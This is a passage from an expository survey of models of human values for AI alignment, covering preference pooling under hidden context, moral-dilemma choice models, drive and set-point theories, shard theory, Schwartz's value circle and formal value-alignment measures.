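If each writer reliably chooses what she prefers, 60% of the comparisons favour *A*. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the answers gives *A* a utility about 0.4 higher than *B*, since the natural logarithm of 60/40 is about 0.4. But *B* has the higher average utility, at 4 compared with 0.6 for *A*.

More data won't correct this. If the writers facing a deadline valued *B* at 1 instead of 10, they would give the same answers, but *A* would have the higher average. Random errors could help, as they do with a single person. If everyone chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the hobbyists would pick *A* only 73% of the time and the other group would almost never pick it, so *A* would win 44% of the comparisons. This works only if both groups are equally noisy, and an observer can't tell that from their choices.

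Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but that the model does not receive as input, such as who is answering, their mood or their instructions. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning against the others. Fitting one model to many people's answers therefore in effect combines them by a vote.

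The result depends on which options are compared. Suppose the company adds comment *C*, which the hobbyists like least and the other group ranks between *B* and *A*. *A* still wins 60% of the time against both *B* and *C*. *B* wins 40% against *A* but 100% against *C*, an average of 70%, so the model now ranks *B* first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

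Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling is harmless if hidden context adds independent errors with the same well-behaved distribution to every option, because the model then ranks the options by average utility. Pooling causes problems when a minority cares much more than the majority. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so it learns to leave the grants out. Average utility isn't always a better guide, though, because it gives a great deal of power to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

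As a partial remedy, they trained a model to output a range of possible utilities for each option. They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpful answers and half rewarded harmless ones, without labels to distinguish the two. In one version, the model attributed 53% of the variation in utility to the answers themselves when it was trained on both halves together, compared with 89% and 77% when it was trained on the halves separately. The drop shows that the combined data is missing information.

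They then gave each answer the lowest score in its range. An ordinary model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. With the lowest scores, one version of the new model did so for 13.4%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2% instead of 68.2%. With average scores, the same model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts, so the improvement came from using the lowest scores.

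### A model of answers to moral dilemmas

A statistician can also model individuals and their group at the same time. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, using answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve. Different characters die in each case. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

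The model describes the survivors of each choice by 18 abstract features, such as how many are old, female or crossing on a red light. A respondent has a weight for each feature, and the utility of a choice is the weighted sum of its features. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the utilities of the two choices into the probability that she swerves. Suppose her weights are 1 for each person saved, an extra 0.8 for a child and −0.5 for someone crossing on red. Swerving would save two adults who crossed on red, so its utility is 2 − 1 = 1. Staying on course would save one child, so its utility is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The probability that she swerves is then 0.31.

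A visitor usually sees only 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that each person's weights come from a normal distribution for that person's group. They infer the individual weights together with the group's averages, the spread around those averages and the correlations between weights. If people who give extra weight to babies also tend to give extra weight to pregnant women, a respondent's answers about babies help estimate the weight that respondent gives to pregnant women, and vice versa.

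To test the model, they selected 10,000 respondents and drew samples of 4 to 128 people from them. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as the samples grew, and it outperformed three simpler models. Two of these gave everyone the same weights, and the third estimated each person's weights without using other people's answers. The comparison suggests that people's moral weights differ, but that other people's answers help in estimating each person's weights.

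Kim and colleagues also analysed response times for 22,451 judgements by 1,727 people in the United States. Respondents took longer when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to one half. The researchers had not used response times to estimate the model's weights, so this is some independent evidence that the model captures which choices people find difficult.

The evidence comes from volunteers' hypothetical decisions in a single kind of dilemma, and the researchers chose the features themselves. With so few answers per person, the model pulls its estimates for an unusual respondent towards the group average. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) later addressed the choice of features with the same data. It used a flexible machine-learning model to find patterns that a simple model misses, then added them to the simple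 model in a form that people can understand.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

These methods usually question each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, instead questioned people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants read descriptions of 60 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how many people depended on them. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. The analysis covers only participants who gave at least 300 answers, who were 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second.

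Stability is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated question that match her more frequent choice, so it cannot be lower than 50%. In the second study, it was above 99% for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% for the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent. The study showed each repeated pair twice per session. Someone who chose by coin toss would average about 59% over 20 showings, so most people's choices were far from random, even on the controversial pairs.

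Boerstler and colleagues also used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature. On the controversial pairs, people's answers were less stable when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43). People also took longer to give their inconsistent answers, which makes carelessness an unlikely explanation.

To test whether the weights themselves changed, the researchers trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on an average of 79.6% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73.4%. Models trained on an artificial participant that followed a fixed rule agreed on 88.6%, because 60 answers are too few to learn even a fixed rule exactly.

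Because the artificial participant never made a random error, the difference between 79.6% and 88.6% doesn't show that people changed how they decide from one session to the next, although Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence of this. A person with fixed weights who chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula would also give inconsistent answers and end up below 88.6%. If the utilities of two patients differed by 1.8, for example, she would choose the one with the higher utility 86% of the time, about as often as the participants repeated their usual choice on the controversial pairs. A fairer comparison would use an artificial participant that made random errors at a realistic rate.

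Whichever explanation of the instability is right, a single answer is least reliable on close calls, which are also the most informative questions about how a person weighs one feature against another. The participants were Americans recruited online who had no stake in the decisions, so doctors or patients might be more or less consistent. Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people more than once when the decision is serious and the questions are hard. A designer also has to decide what to do when someone is indifferent between two patients, since the outcome still matters to the patients.

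## Values as drives, set points and learned associations

The statistical models represent values as hidden quantities and include little about how a brain produces them. Other theorists start with the mechanism, identifying values with the parts of the brain that evaluate things or with what those parts learn. They have to explain how a creature that starts out with hunger, pain and a wish for company comes to care about honesty.

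### Pugh's value-driven decision system

George Pugh ran a company that designed automated decision systems, and he noticed that its designs were coming to resemble the brain. He published the idea as a book, *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, in 1977, and *Values and the Theory of Motivation* (Pugh, 1979) gives a shorter account of it.

The simplest automated systems classify a situation and look up a fixed response. In a complex environment the list of situations becomes unmanageable, so engineers build what Pugh calls a value-driven decision system, which works as follows:

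1. It interprets incoming data and updates a model of its surroundings.
2. It proposes several actions.
3. It uses the model to project the outcome of each action.
4. It scores each outcome with a value function.
5. It carries out the action with the highest score.

The designer or user has to supply the value function, and small changes to it can greatly change the system's behaviour. In Pugh's theory, evolution supplied this function for humans. People inherit an innate motivation system that produces value signals such as pain, hunger, joy, pride and shame. The brain attaches these signals to an experience before the experience reaches conscious thought, much as it attaches colours to objects, so the signals become part of a person's model of the world. When Anna imagines Ben's face after a frank verdict on his novel, she also imagines how bad she will feel. The signals feel different,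 but she can compare them because each has a positive or negative value on a single scale of pleasure and displeasure.

Pugh calls the innate signals primary values. Secondary values are the habits, rules of thumb and ethical principles that people learn because projecting every outcome takes too long. Chess players similarly assign points to the pieces. Only checkmate matters in the end, but the points help them judge an exchange without working through the rest of the game. Pugh adds that some chess programs use the points as their only criterion, which makes the points primary values for those programs.

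Cultural values are secondary values that people pass on. Pugh observed that most of them concern how we would like others to behave, and he thought gossip helped to enforce them. Children adopt these values because they want to be admired. He argued that this desire survived because people tend to admire cooperative behaviour and get angry at antisocial behaviour, so someone who did not care what others thought would risk exclusion from the group. When Anna wants to do one thing and feels she ought to do another, her selfish signals conflict with her desire for acceptance.

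The theory predicts that people have many primary values with complicated links to experience, whereas earlier motivation theorists tried to assume as few as possible. It also implies that the desire for admiration will encourage less cooperation in a large city, where most encounters are between strangers. Pugh supports the theory with research on the brain's reward system and his experience with automated systems. He reports no experiment designed to test it, and he expected scientists to take many years to reach a verdict.

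Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people can compare options only by reference to a specific "covering value", which may depend on their current goals or state. Anna can compare two comments for honesty or for kindness, but she may have no universal scale on which to compare honesty with kindness. If so, they conclude, models of choice would have to use ranks and simple rules instead of utilities. Anna's ability to choose is not enough to defend Pugh's single scale, because she could follow a rule such as "honesty first, then kindness", which needs no common scale.

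### Feedback and the control of perception

Pugh considered feedback loops adequate only for fairly simple problems. In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, the engineer William Powers built a whole theory of behaviour on them, perceptual control theory. He held that people act to keep their perceptions close to internal reference levels.

Suppose Anna wants Ben to seem cheerful, with a reference level of 8 on a scale of 10. Let *d* be how cheerful he would seem without her, and *o* the amount her encouragement adds, so that she perceives *p* = *o* + *d*. Her encouragement is proportional to the gap between the reference level *r* and her perception, so *o* = *G*(*r* − *p*), where *G* is the gain. Solving for *p* gives

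*p* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*)

Let *G* be 9. In a good week, *d* is 6, so Anna provides 1.8 units of encouragement and Ben seems 7.8 cheerful. In a bad week, *d* is 2, so she provides 5.4 units and he seems 7.4 cheerful. Her encouragement triples, but how cheerful he seems to her hardly changes. An observer comparing the two weeks might even conclude that encouragement makes Ben slightly less cheerful.

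Powers proposed a test that avoids this mistake. The observer guesses which variable Anna is controlling, disturbs it, and checks whether she acts to cancel the disturbance. If a bad review lowers Ben's spirits and Anna encourages him more, she may be controlling his apparent mood. If she does nothing, she probably isn't controlling it.

In the full theory, the loops form a hierarchy in which each sets the reference levels for the loops below it. Anna's idea of a good friend determines how cheerful she wants Ben to seem, which determines how warmly she speaks. Her values are among the reference levels near the top. The best evidence comes from tracking tasks, where people use a handle to keep a cursor on a target while a computer pushes the cursor away. Simple control models reproduce their hand movements closely. It is much harder to measure how people control something like being a good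 friend.

The theory also has trouble with values that concern the world rather than how it appears. If Ben learns to hide his disappointment, the loop in the example is satisfied and Anna stops encouraging him. But if she cares about Ben, she wants him to be well, not just look well. A defender can add a higher loop for "I know how Ben really feels", but a convincing enough deception would satisfy that one too.

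### Reward as a return to a set point

A thermostat already has the right response built in, whereas an animal has to learn which actions will correct which deviations. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, therefore combined feedback control with reinforcement learning. Let *H* be the state of the body, a list of variables *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as blood sugar and temperature. Each variable has a set point *h*ᵢ*. The animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

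*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The numbers *m* and *n* determine how steeply the drive rises. If an outcome changes the body's state by *K*, its reward is the resulting reduction in drive:

*r*(*H*, *K*) = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Suppose the set point for Anna's energy is 10 and a meal adds 3. In the simplest version, *m* and *n* are both 1. If her energy is at 4, the meal reduces her distance from the set point from 6 to 3, so the reward is 3. If her energy is at 9, the meal takes her to 12 and the distance rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1. The same meal is good when her energy is below 8.5 and bad when it is above.

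Keramati and Gutkin need *n* to be greater than *m*, and *m* greater than 1, to match what animals do. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the distance:

| Energy before the meal | Reward if *m* = *n* = 1 | Reward if *n* = 4, *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 27 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 9 | −1 | −3 |

The meal is now more rewarding the hungrier Anna is. Other unmet needs make it less rewarding. If her energy is at 4 and she is also 5 units short of water, the reward for the meal falls from 27 to about 17. Experiments have found both patterns in animals. For example, hungrier rats work harder for food, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

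Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking this reward amounts to keeping the body stable, as long as the animal discounts the future. A version with separate time steps shows why. If *D*ₜ is the drive at step *t* and *γ* is the discount factor, the total discounted reward is

*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

The animal can't change *D*₀, so it maximises its reward by minimising its discounted future drives. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel and only the first and last matter, so nearly starving and then recovering would bring the same total reward as eating regularly. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount the future, but this argument depends on their definition of reward. If the animal instead received a penalty at every step equal to its current drive, it would have an incentive to stay near its set points even without discounting.

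The evidence is mainly that simulations of the model reproduce the results of earlier experiments. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to correct a deviation before it happened, which a simple thermostat can't do. The theory also predicts that animals can learn to do this through voluntary actions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold.

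In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not a key that delivered it directly to the stomach. The simplest version of the theory does not easily explain this result, because both reduce the need for water. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain estimates an outcome's effect from its taste and smell. This also explains why animals seek saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. The assumption is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can often explain an unexpected preference as a wrong estimate.

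### Which values have a set point

A set point describes a value well if a person can have too much of what they value. Warmth, food, rest and excitement are clear examples. Company may be another, since many people who feel lonely after a week alone also long for solitude after a week with relatives. Someone can also want a certain amount of order in the house without wanting it spotless.

Truthfulness does not obviously fit the set-point model. If Anna has told the truth all week, she has no less reason to tell it today, and being honest once more would not overshoot a target. We could formally set the target at zero lies and count each lie as a deviation. But she could then deviate in only one direction, and telling the truth tomorrow would not undo today's lie as a meal undoes hunger, so the set point would amount to a penalty for lying.

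Some values also concern things outside the person who holds them. Anna may want Ben's novel to find readers after she dies, when she will have no bodily state to regulate. A defender of the theory can say that she wants this now because the thought of it reduces some present drive. That may explain why she has the wish, but it doesn't make drive reduction the thing she wishes for.

### Inherited emotions and learned concepts

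Theories of how people acquire such values are mostly semiformal. They differ on how much is innate and how innate signals become attached to learned ideas.

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) divides human values into three components: values that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian component is based on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems in the older parts of the brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Honesty is not one of these systems, so on this account it would have to develop as people used their intelligence to pursue care, play and the others in a complicated society.

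Sarma and Hay propose this as a starting point for an AI system that learns values, since a system with a good initial guess needs fewer examples. They also hope that many conflicts between people are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may really want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both.

If their hypothesis is right, human and animal behaviour should reveal similar underlying goals. They suggest testing this by applying inverse reinforcement learning to videos of humans and other mammals and comparing the results. The anatomical similarities among mammals are good evidence of a shared emotional inheritance. But two people can share all seven systems and still disagree about euthanasia, and the list of systems does not specify what options are available to them. The video test would also need a model of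 how each species makes choices, so a difference in the inferred goals might only reflect a difference in how the species make mistakes.

Sotala says more about how learning could turn rewards into abstract values. The brain benefits from grouping situations that reliably lead to the same reward under a single concept. He suggests that it records the concept's value partly through affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling the concept carries. If Anna's honesty has often led to trust and affection, the concept of honesty may come to feel good to her. She may then value honesty for its own sake, even when it brings no reward.

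DeepMind trained a neural network to play Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, the network formed similar representations of screens with similar expected rewards, including some screens that looked quite different. Reward learning can therefore group different-looking situations by expected reward, but this does not show that people acquire moral concepts in the same way.

Sotala's mechanism also implies that feelings should spread from a situation to whatever leads to it. He cites therapists' accounts of people who fear snakes, avoid the zoo because it has snakes, and then become anxious about any occasion where someone might invite them there. Moral judgements can similarly seem to come from a feeling about a concept, with the reasons added later. In a study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, people condemned incest between adult siblings in a story and mentioned the risk of birth defects,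 although the story said the couple had used contraception.

Evidence that wanting and liking involve separate brain processes complicates the account. A person can crave something without enjoying it, so pleasant feelings can't reflect everything the brain has learned to pursue. Sotala focuses on liking because he thinks it is closer to what people truly value, but he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

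### Values that depend on context

Sotala's concepts could in principle apply everywhere, but Quintin Pope and Alex Turner expect values to be more tied to particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner then worked, describes their proposal. In their account, when a friend smiles at Anna, her brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After many such events, she has a "friendship shard", which influences her decisions in situations like those that formed it. Her values are all her shards together.

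Reward has a different role in shard theory than in Pugh's theory, which makes innate signals the final test of a person's principles. In shard theory, reward helped to create Anna's concern for Ben, but she now cares about Ben himself. She could therefore refuse a drug that gave her the pleasure of friendship without a friend. Pugh's theory can also explain the refusal, since Anna may expect to feel ashamed of taking the drug, so such cases don't settle which theory is right.

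The theory predicts more clearly that the strength of a value will vary with the situation. Pope and Turner give the example of a person who would ruin expensive clothes to rescue a child drowning in front of her, but would not spend the same amount to save a child far away. The example fits the theory, although distance could also matter for other reasons, such as doubts about whether the money would help.

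In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the proposal with research in psychology and neuroscience. The proposal's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, the learning of associations between situations, actions and rewards. In Pope and Turner's example, a baby who likes juice learns to grab the pouch, then to move towards it, then to predict where it will be. ErisApprentice mainly objects that the theory omits top-down influences, which can make learning less tied to particular situations. For example, Anna might read one persuasive book about farming and stop eating meat at home, in restaurants and at her mother's house, without being rewarded for it in each place. Pope and Turner could answer that she already had a general shard for acting on good arguments, but they would then have to explain how a shard becomes that general.

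### How innate drives could reach learned ideas

Turner's 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, listed in LessWrong's *Human Values* index, also argues that genes probably can't specify abstract values directly. The brain learns concepts such as "my friend is disappointed" during life. Genes cannot determine in advance which cells will represent such a concept, so they cannot specify a circuit that connects to those cells and makes people care about disappointed friends.

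Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety, has tried to explain how innate social drives could work despite this problem. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which contains innate drives and consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem can recognise simple signs of another person, such as a face or a voice. In his proposal, the brain learns from these signs to produce a signal whenever it is thinking about someone, even when nobody is there. When Anna imagines Ben's pain, she also has a faint involuntary reaction. The steering subsystem can combine this reaction with the signal that she is thinking about someone, and make the thought unpleasant without understanding anything about Ben.

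In essays from November 2025, Byrnes distinguishes two effects of this mechanism. "Sympathy reward" makes it pleasant to think of a friend being happy and unpleasant to think of him suffering. "Approval reward" arises when the other person's feelings are about oneself, as when Anna enjoys the thought that Ben admires her. Imagined approval can have the same effect, which would help explain why people take pride in good conduct that nobody sees.

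Byrnes's account predicts that sympathy can also lead people to turn away from suffering. If thinking about someone's suffering hurts Anna, she can relieve her discomfort by helping, by avoiding the subject, or by ceasing to see the sufferer as a person like herself. People do all of these things, but other theories of empathy can explain them too, and nobody has confirmed that the human brain contains the particular circuit Byrnes describes. His account is more specific than most of its rivals about where to look, since the relevant cells should be in the hypothalamus or brainstem.

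### A mind with several parts

In Byrnes's theory, brain circuits deliver rewards to a learning system. Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) starts instead from predictive processing, the theory that the brain predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. The brain can reduce an error by changing the prediction or by acting to make it come true. On this view, a goal is a prediction that the brain holds fixed. If Anna is hungry but her brain keeps predicting that she is well fed, she can correct the error by eating.

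This is mathematically close to a set point. Keramati and Gutkin point out that their drive can also be a measure of surprise, −ln *p*(*H*), where *p*(*H*) is the probability of finding the organism in state *H*. If *p*(*H*) is a normal distribution centered on the set point, surprise rises with the square of the distance from it.

Kulveit adds that the mind contains many such models, which behave like semi-independent agents with different aims. Anna's choices depend on how these models interact, so they need not come from a single utility function. Her beliefs and values may not be cleanly separable either, because both are predictions.

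His account implies that different questions can draw out different parts of a person. If someone asks Anna what a kind friend would do and later what an honest critic would do, she may sincerely endorse praise the first time and criticism the second. Framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes people's answers, fit this prediction, but they also fit theories in which a unified person makes errors. A standard objection to predictive processing is that the easiest way to avoid surprise would be to sit in a dark, silent room. Defenders of predictive processing reply that people expect food, company and variety, so the room would soon surprise them. This reply treats people's values as part of their expectations, so defenders must then explain why some expectations motivate action while others are revised to fit the facts.

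### Coverage and testability

Three of Sotala's criteria show most clearly where each account is strong or weak.

| Account | Testable predictions | Inner conflict | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pugh's decision system | Mostly qualitative | Selfish signals against the wish for admiration | Project outcomes and add up the signals |
| Homeostatic reward | Measurable in animals | Competing bodily needs | Only if regulated variables change |
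| Mammalian values | One proposed comparison | Conflicting emotions | Left to cognition and culture |
| Concepts charged with feeling | No new ones, by Sotala's own account | Partly, as mixed feelings | Simulate how the person would react |
| Shard theory | Values vary with context | Shards favouring different actions | Depends on which shards become active |
| Multi-agent mind | Answers vary with the question | Central to the theory | No definite rule |
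| Innate social drives | Specific brain circuits | Other drives against approval | Through related concepts |

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is the most testable of these theories because it has equations and measurable variables, but it covers the fewest values. The accounts that extend to honesty or friendship don't specify how much reward it takes to form a value or how strongly that value influences later choices. Two of these accounts could both fit everything Anna does but explain it differently.

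All of these theories can represent differences between people through different innate sensitivities or experiences. They can also represent change, since learning continues throughout life. But they give a designer little help with a particular person unless someone can measure that person's drives or reconstruct much of their history.

### A cause of valuing is not yet a value

Suppose Anna became honest because her grandmother gave her sweets for owning up to things. The sweets help to explain her honesty, but she isn't honest for the sake of sweets, and learning how she became honest would give her no reason to start lying. Evolutionary explanations of values work the same way. Pugh describes a little girl who feels protective towards a puppy because it has some of the features that make babies appealing. Her feelings may exist because they helped her ancestors to raise children, but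 she cares about the puppy itself.

The larger difficulty is that the same mechanisms produce desires that people reject. Nicotine creates a craving through the brain's reward system, and evolution left people capable of rage and jealousy. If a value is whatever a drive or a history of reward makes someone pursue, then a smoker who wishes she could quit still values cigarettes. Boltzmann rationality seems to have the same implication.

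Pugh answers that people have no choice about their ultimate criteria. He writes that asking whether someone ought to decide by her innate signals is like asking whether the sun ought to set. He accepts that people often choose objectives badly, but he judges those choices by the same signals. Even if nobody can escape these signals, they may not be a good standard. A person who can't stop feeling jealous can still think jealousy is a poor guide to how she should treat her husband.

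Sotala's emphasis on liking deals with some of these cases, since it implies that a smoker who craves cigarettes without enjoying them does not value them. But many smokers do enjoy them, and someone who sits up every night with a dying parent may enjoy none of it and still regard it as the most important thing she has done.

Another answer is that disowning a desire is part of the mechanism. The smoker may dislike the idea of being a smoker or, in Byrnes's terms, may imagine the disapproval of people she admires. This reasonably explains how the conflict arises, but the craving and the disapproval have the same general kind of cause, so the explanation doesn't determine which of them expresses her values. It would be a mistake always to side with the disapproval. A man who grew up among people who despised homosexuality may be ashamed of loving another man, and many people would say that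 he should give up the shame.

Knowing the mechanism can still improve a choice model. If an observer knows that hunger makes Anna irritable, he can give less weight to what she says about Ben's novel just before lunch. But this relies on the normative assumption that her opinion after lunch is closer to what she values. Whether seeking saccharin is an error also depends on a normative assumption. An animal that seeks it makes an error by the standard of the body's need for energy, but someone who drinks diet cola because she likes the taste and doesn't want the calories does not.

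## Values as named concepts with weights

People usually describe what they value with words such as honesty, security or fairness. Some psychologists and computer scientists start by listing these concepts, give each one a number for how much it matters to a person or group, and work out how well an action or rule fits the weighted list. Anna's weighted sum of honesty and kindness was a small model of this kind, with invented scores. A fuller theory has to specify which concepts belong on the list, how to measure each one, and how to find the weights.

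### Schwartz's ten values

The usual list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who published his theory of basic values in 1992. He regards values as beliefs about desirable goals. They are tied to feelings, apply across many situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and differ in importance. He distinguishes ten of them by the motive behind each:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
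| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (personal success), power (status and control) |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint and obedience), tradition (respect for custom) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one knows), universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature) |

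Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, in the order of the table, so that universalism is next to self-direction. The tenth value, hedonism, lies between stimulation and achievement. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, while opposite ones tend to conflict. For example, someone who seeks novelty often has to give up some stability, so stimulation is roughly opposite security.

In Schwartz's original survey, people rate items such as "equality" as guiding principles in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance), and a person's score for a value is their average rating of its items. Researchers then plot the items so that those with similar patterns of ratings are close together. In samples from more than 80 countries, the items have generally formed regions in roughly the predicted order, although neighbouring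 values sometimes merge. This is good evidence that people in many cultures organise these concepts in a similar way. The ratings are less consistently related to behaviour. Anat Bardi and Schwartz found in 2003 that ratings of stimulation and tradition were closely related to matching behaviour, but ratings of security and benevolence were only weakly related to it.

The ten values are also broad. Honesty and helpfulness are both items under benevolence, so Anna's conflict over Ben's novel falls within a single value, and her benevolence score can't predict what she will tell him.

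### The alignment of a norm with a value

A survey can show how much people care about security, but not whether a particular rule makes them more secure. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) represents values as preferences between states of the world. It then defines a norm's alignment with a value as how much more or less preferred future states become under that norm.

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, build on this idea and describe it in terms of a Markov decision process. A norm changes what happens when people act. Without an income tax, for example, payday adds a person's whole salary to her savings, while a 20% tax means that it adds only 80%. Let Pref(*s*, *s*′) be a number between −1 and 1 that is positive if state *s*′ is better than *s* by the standard of value *v*. If *P* is the set of paths that can occur under norm *n*, and |*p*| is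 the number of steps in path *p*, then

Align(*n*, *v*) = (1/|*P*|) Σₚ (1/|*p*|) Σ Pref(*s*, *s*′)

The inner sum covers the steps of each path, and the outer sum covers all the paths. To compare two norms, we subtract one norm's alignment from the other's. We can also average the preferences over several values or people.

Barez and Torr apply this to a self-driving car. If the norm is "always drive slowly", the car stays in a safe state, so the norm's alignment with safety is 0. If the norm is "drive fast when safe", the car can go from safe to unsafe (−0.2) and then have an accident (−0.4). They put the average over four possible paths at about −0.22, so driving slowly is better aligned with safety.

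The formula measures change rather than how good the states are. A car that starts out wrecked and stays wrecked also scores 0. If each preference is the difference between two states' scores, the steps on a path add up to the last score minus the first, so an accident followed by a full repair would total 0. The formula also gives every path the same weight, however unlikely it is. Barez and Torr acknowledge this last simplification and say nobody has yet tested their version empirically. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra illustrate the earlier model with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

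### From a concept to something measurable

Someone still has to decide what makes one state fairer than another. For this purpose, Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, propose a value taxonomy, a diagram that leads from a general concept to properties that a computer can check. Formally, it is a triple (*N*, *E*, *I*):

- *N* is a set of nodes. Some are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity", and others are measurable properties, which can appear only at the bottom.
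- *E* is a set of arrows from more general nodes to more specific ones. They can't form a loop, but a node can have several parents. For example, equal treatment can belong under both equality and social justice.
- *I* assigns importance to nodes. Osman and d'Inverno use a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative number means opposition.

The main example is uHelp, an app that people use to ask others in their social network for everyday help. A group of single parents in Barcelona understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody would keep asking for help without offering any. Older people would mostly ask for help and not volunteer, so a community supporting them understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy contains both groundings of fairness, and each community assigns its own importance to them.

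Osman and d'Inverno, unlike Schwartz, let the structure of values differ between groups, as well as their importance. They report, for example, that firefighters in Costa Rica and Catalonia had very different values.

To score a community's behaviour, they multiply each property's importance by how far the behaviour satisfies it, then average the results. Suppose balanced give and take has an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while even division of work has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment is (0.5 + 0.45)/2 = 0.475. Keeping a third property in the taxonomy with an importance of 0 would lower the alignment to about 0.32, because the same total would be divided by three instead of two.

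The rule for importance has a similar problem. It requires a parent's importance to be an average of its children's, so that fairness can't matter more than the most important thing it includes. But suppose a community counts only an even workload as fairness, with an importance of 0.9. If its members then decide that small rewards for unpleasant tasks are also part of fairness, with an importance of 0.1, the importance of fairness drops to 0.5, although they care about an even workload as much as before.

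Osman and d'Inverno are also working with doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. The hospital had already adopted four standard values of medical ethics, and three doctors agreed on their order of importance there: justice, non-maleficence (not causing harm), autonomy and beneficence (doing good). Cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life also came up in discussion. The researchers are developing AI that gives feedback on how well medical decisions align with the four values. They also want to analyse the hospital's protocols and the resulting behaviour to show when and how a protocol should change. They describe this as work in progress and report no results on whether the feedback improves decisions.

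### Learning the measures and the weights

Writing all this down by hand takes a lot of work, so Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn it from data. They begin with a list of value names and define three things:

- An alignment function gives each option a number for how well it promotes one value.
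- A grounding function is the list of alignment functions for all the values.
- A person's value system is her ranking of the options. A weighted sum of the alignments represents this ranking, and the weights show how much each value matters to her.

They illustrate this with two car routes:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
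| By the highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still takes the highway, which is less efficient, because it saves so much fuel. But "twice the weight" is meaningful only relative to the units used for each score. If we measured time in units a tenth as long, the efficiency scores would be −18 and −21, and the driver would choose the city route with the same weights.

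In the first of two learning stages, experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time and indicate how much better one is than the other. A neural network then learns a reward function for that value, using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert differences in reward into strengths of preference. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons here because optimal behaviour shows only which option is best.

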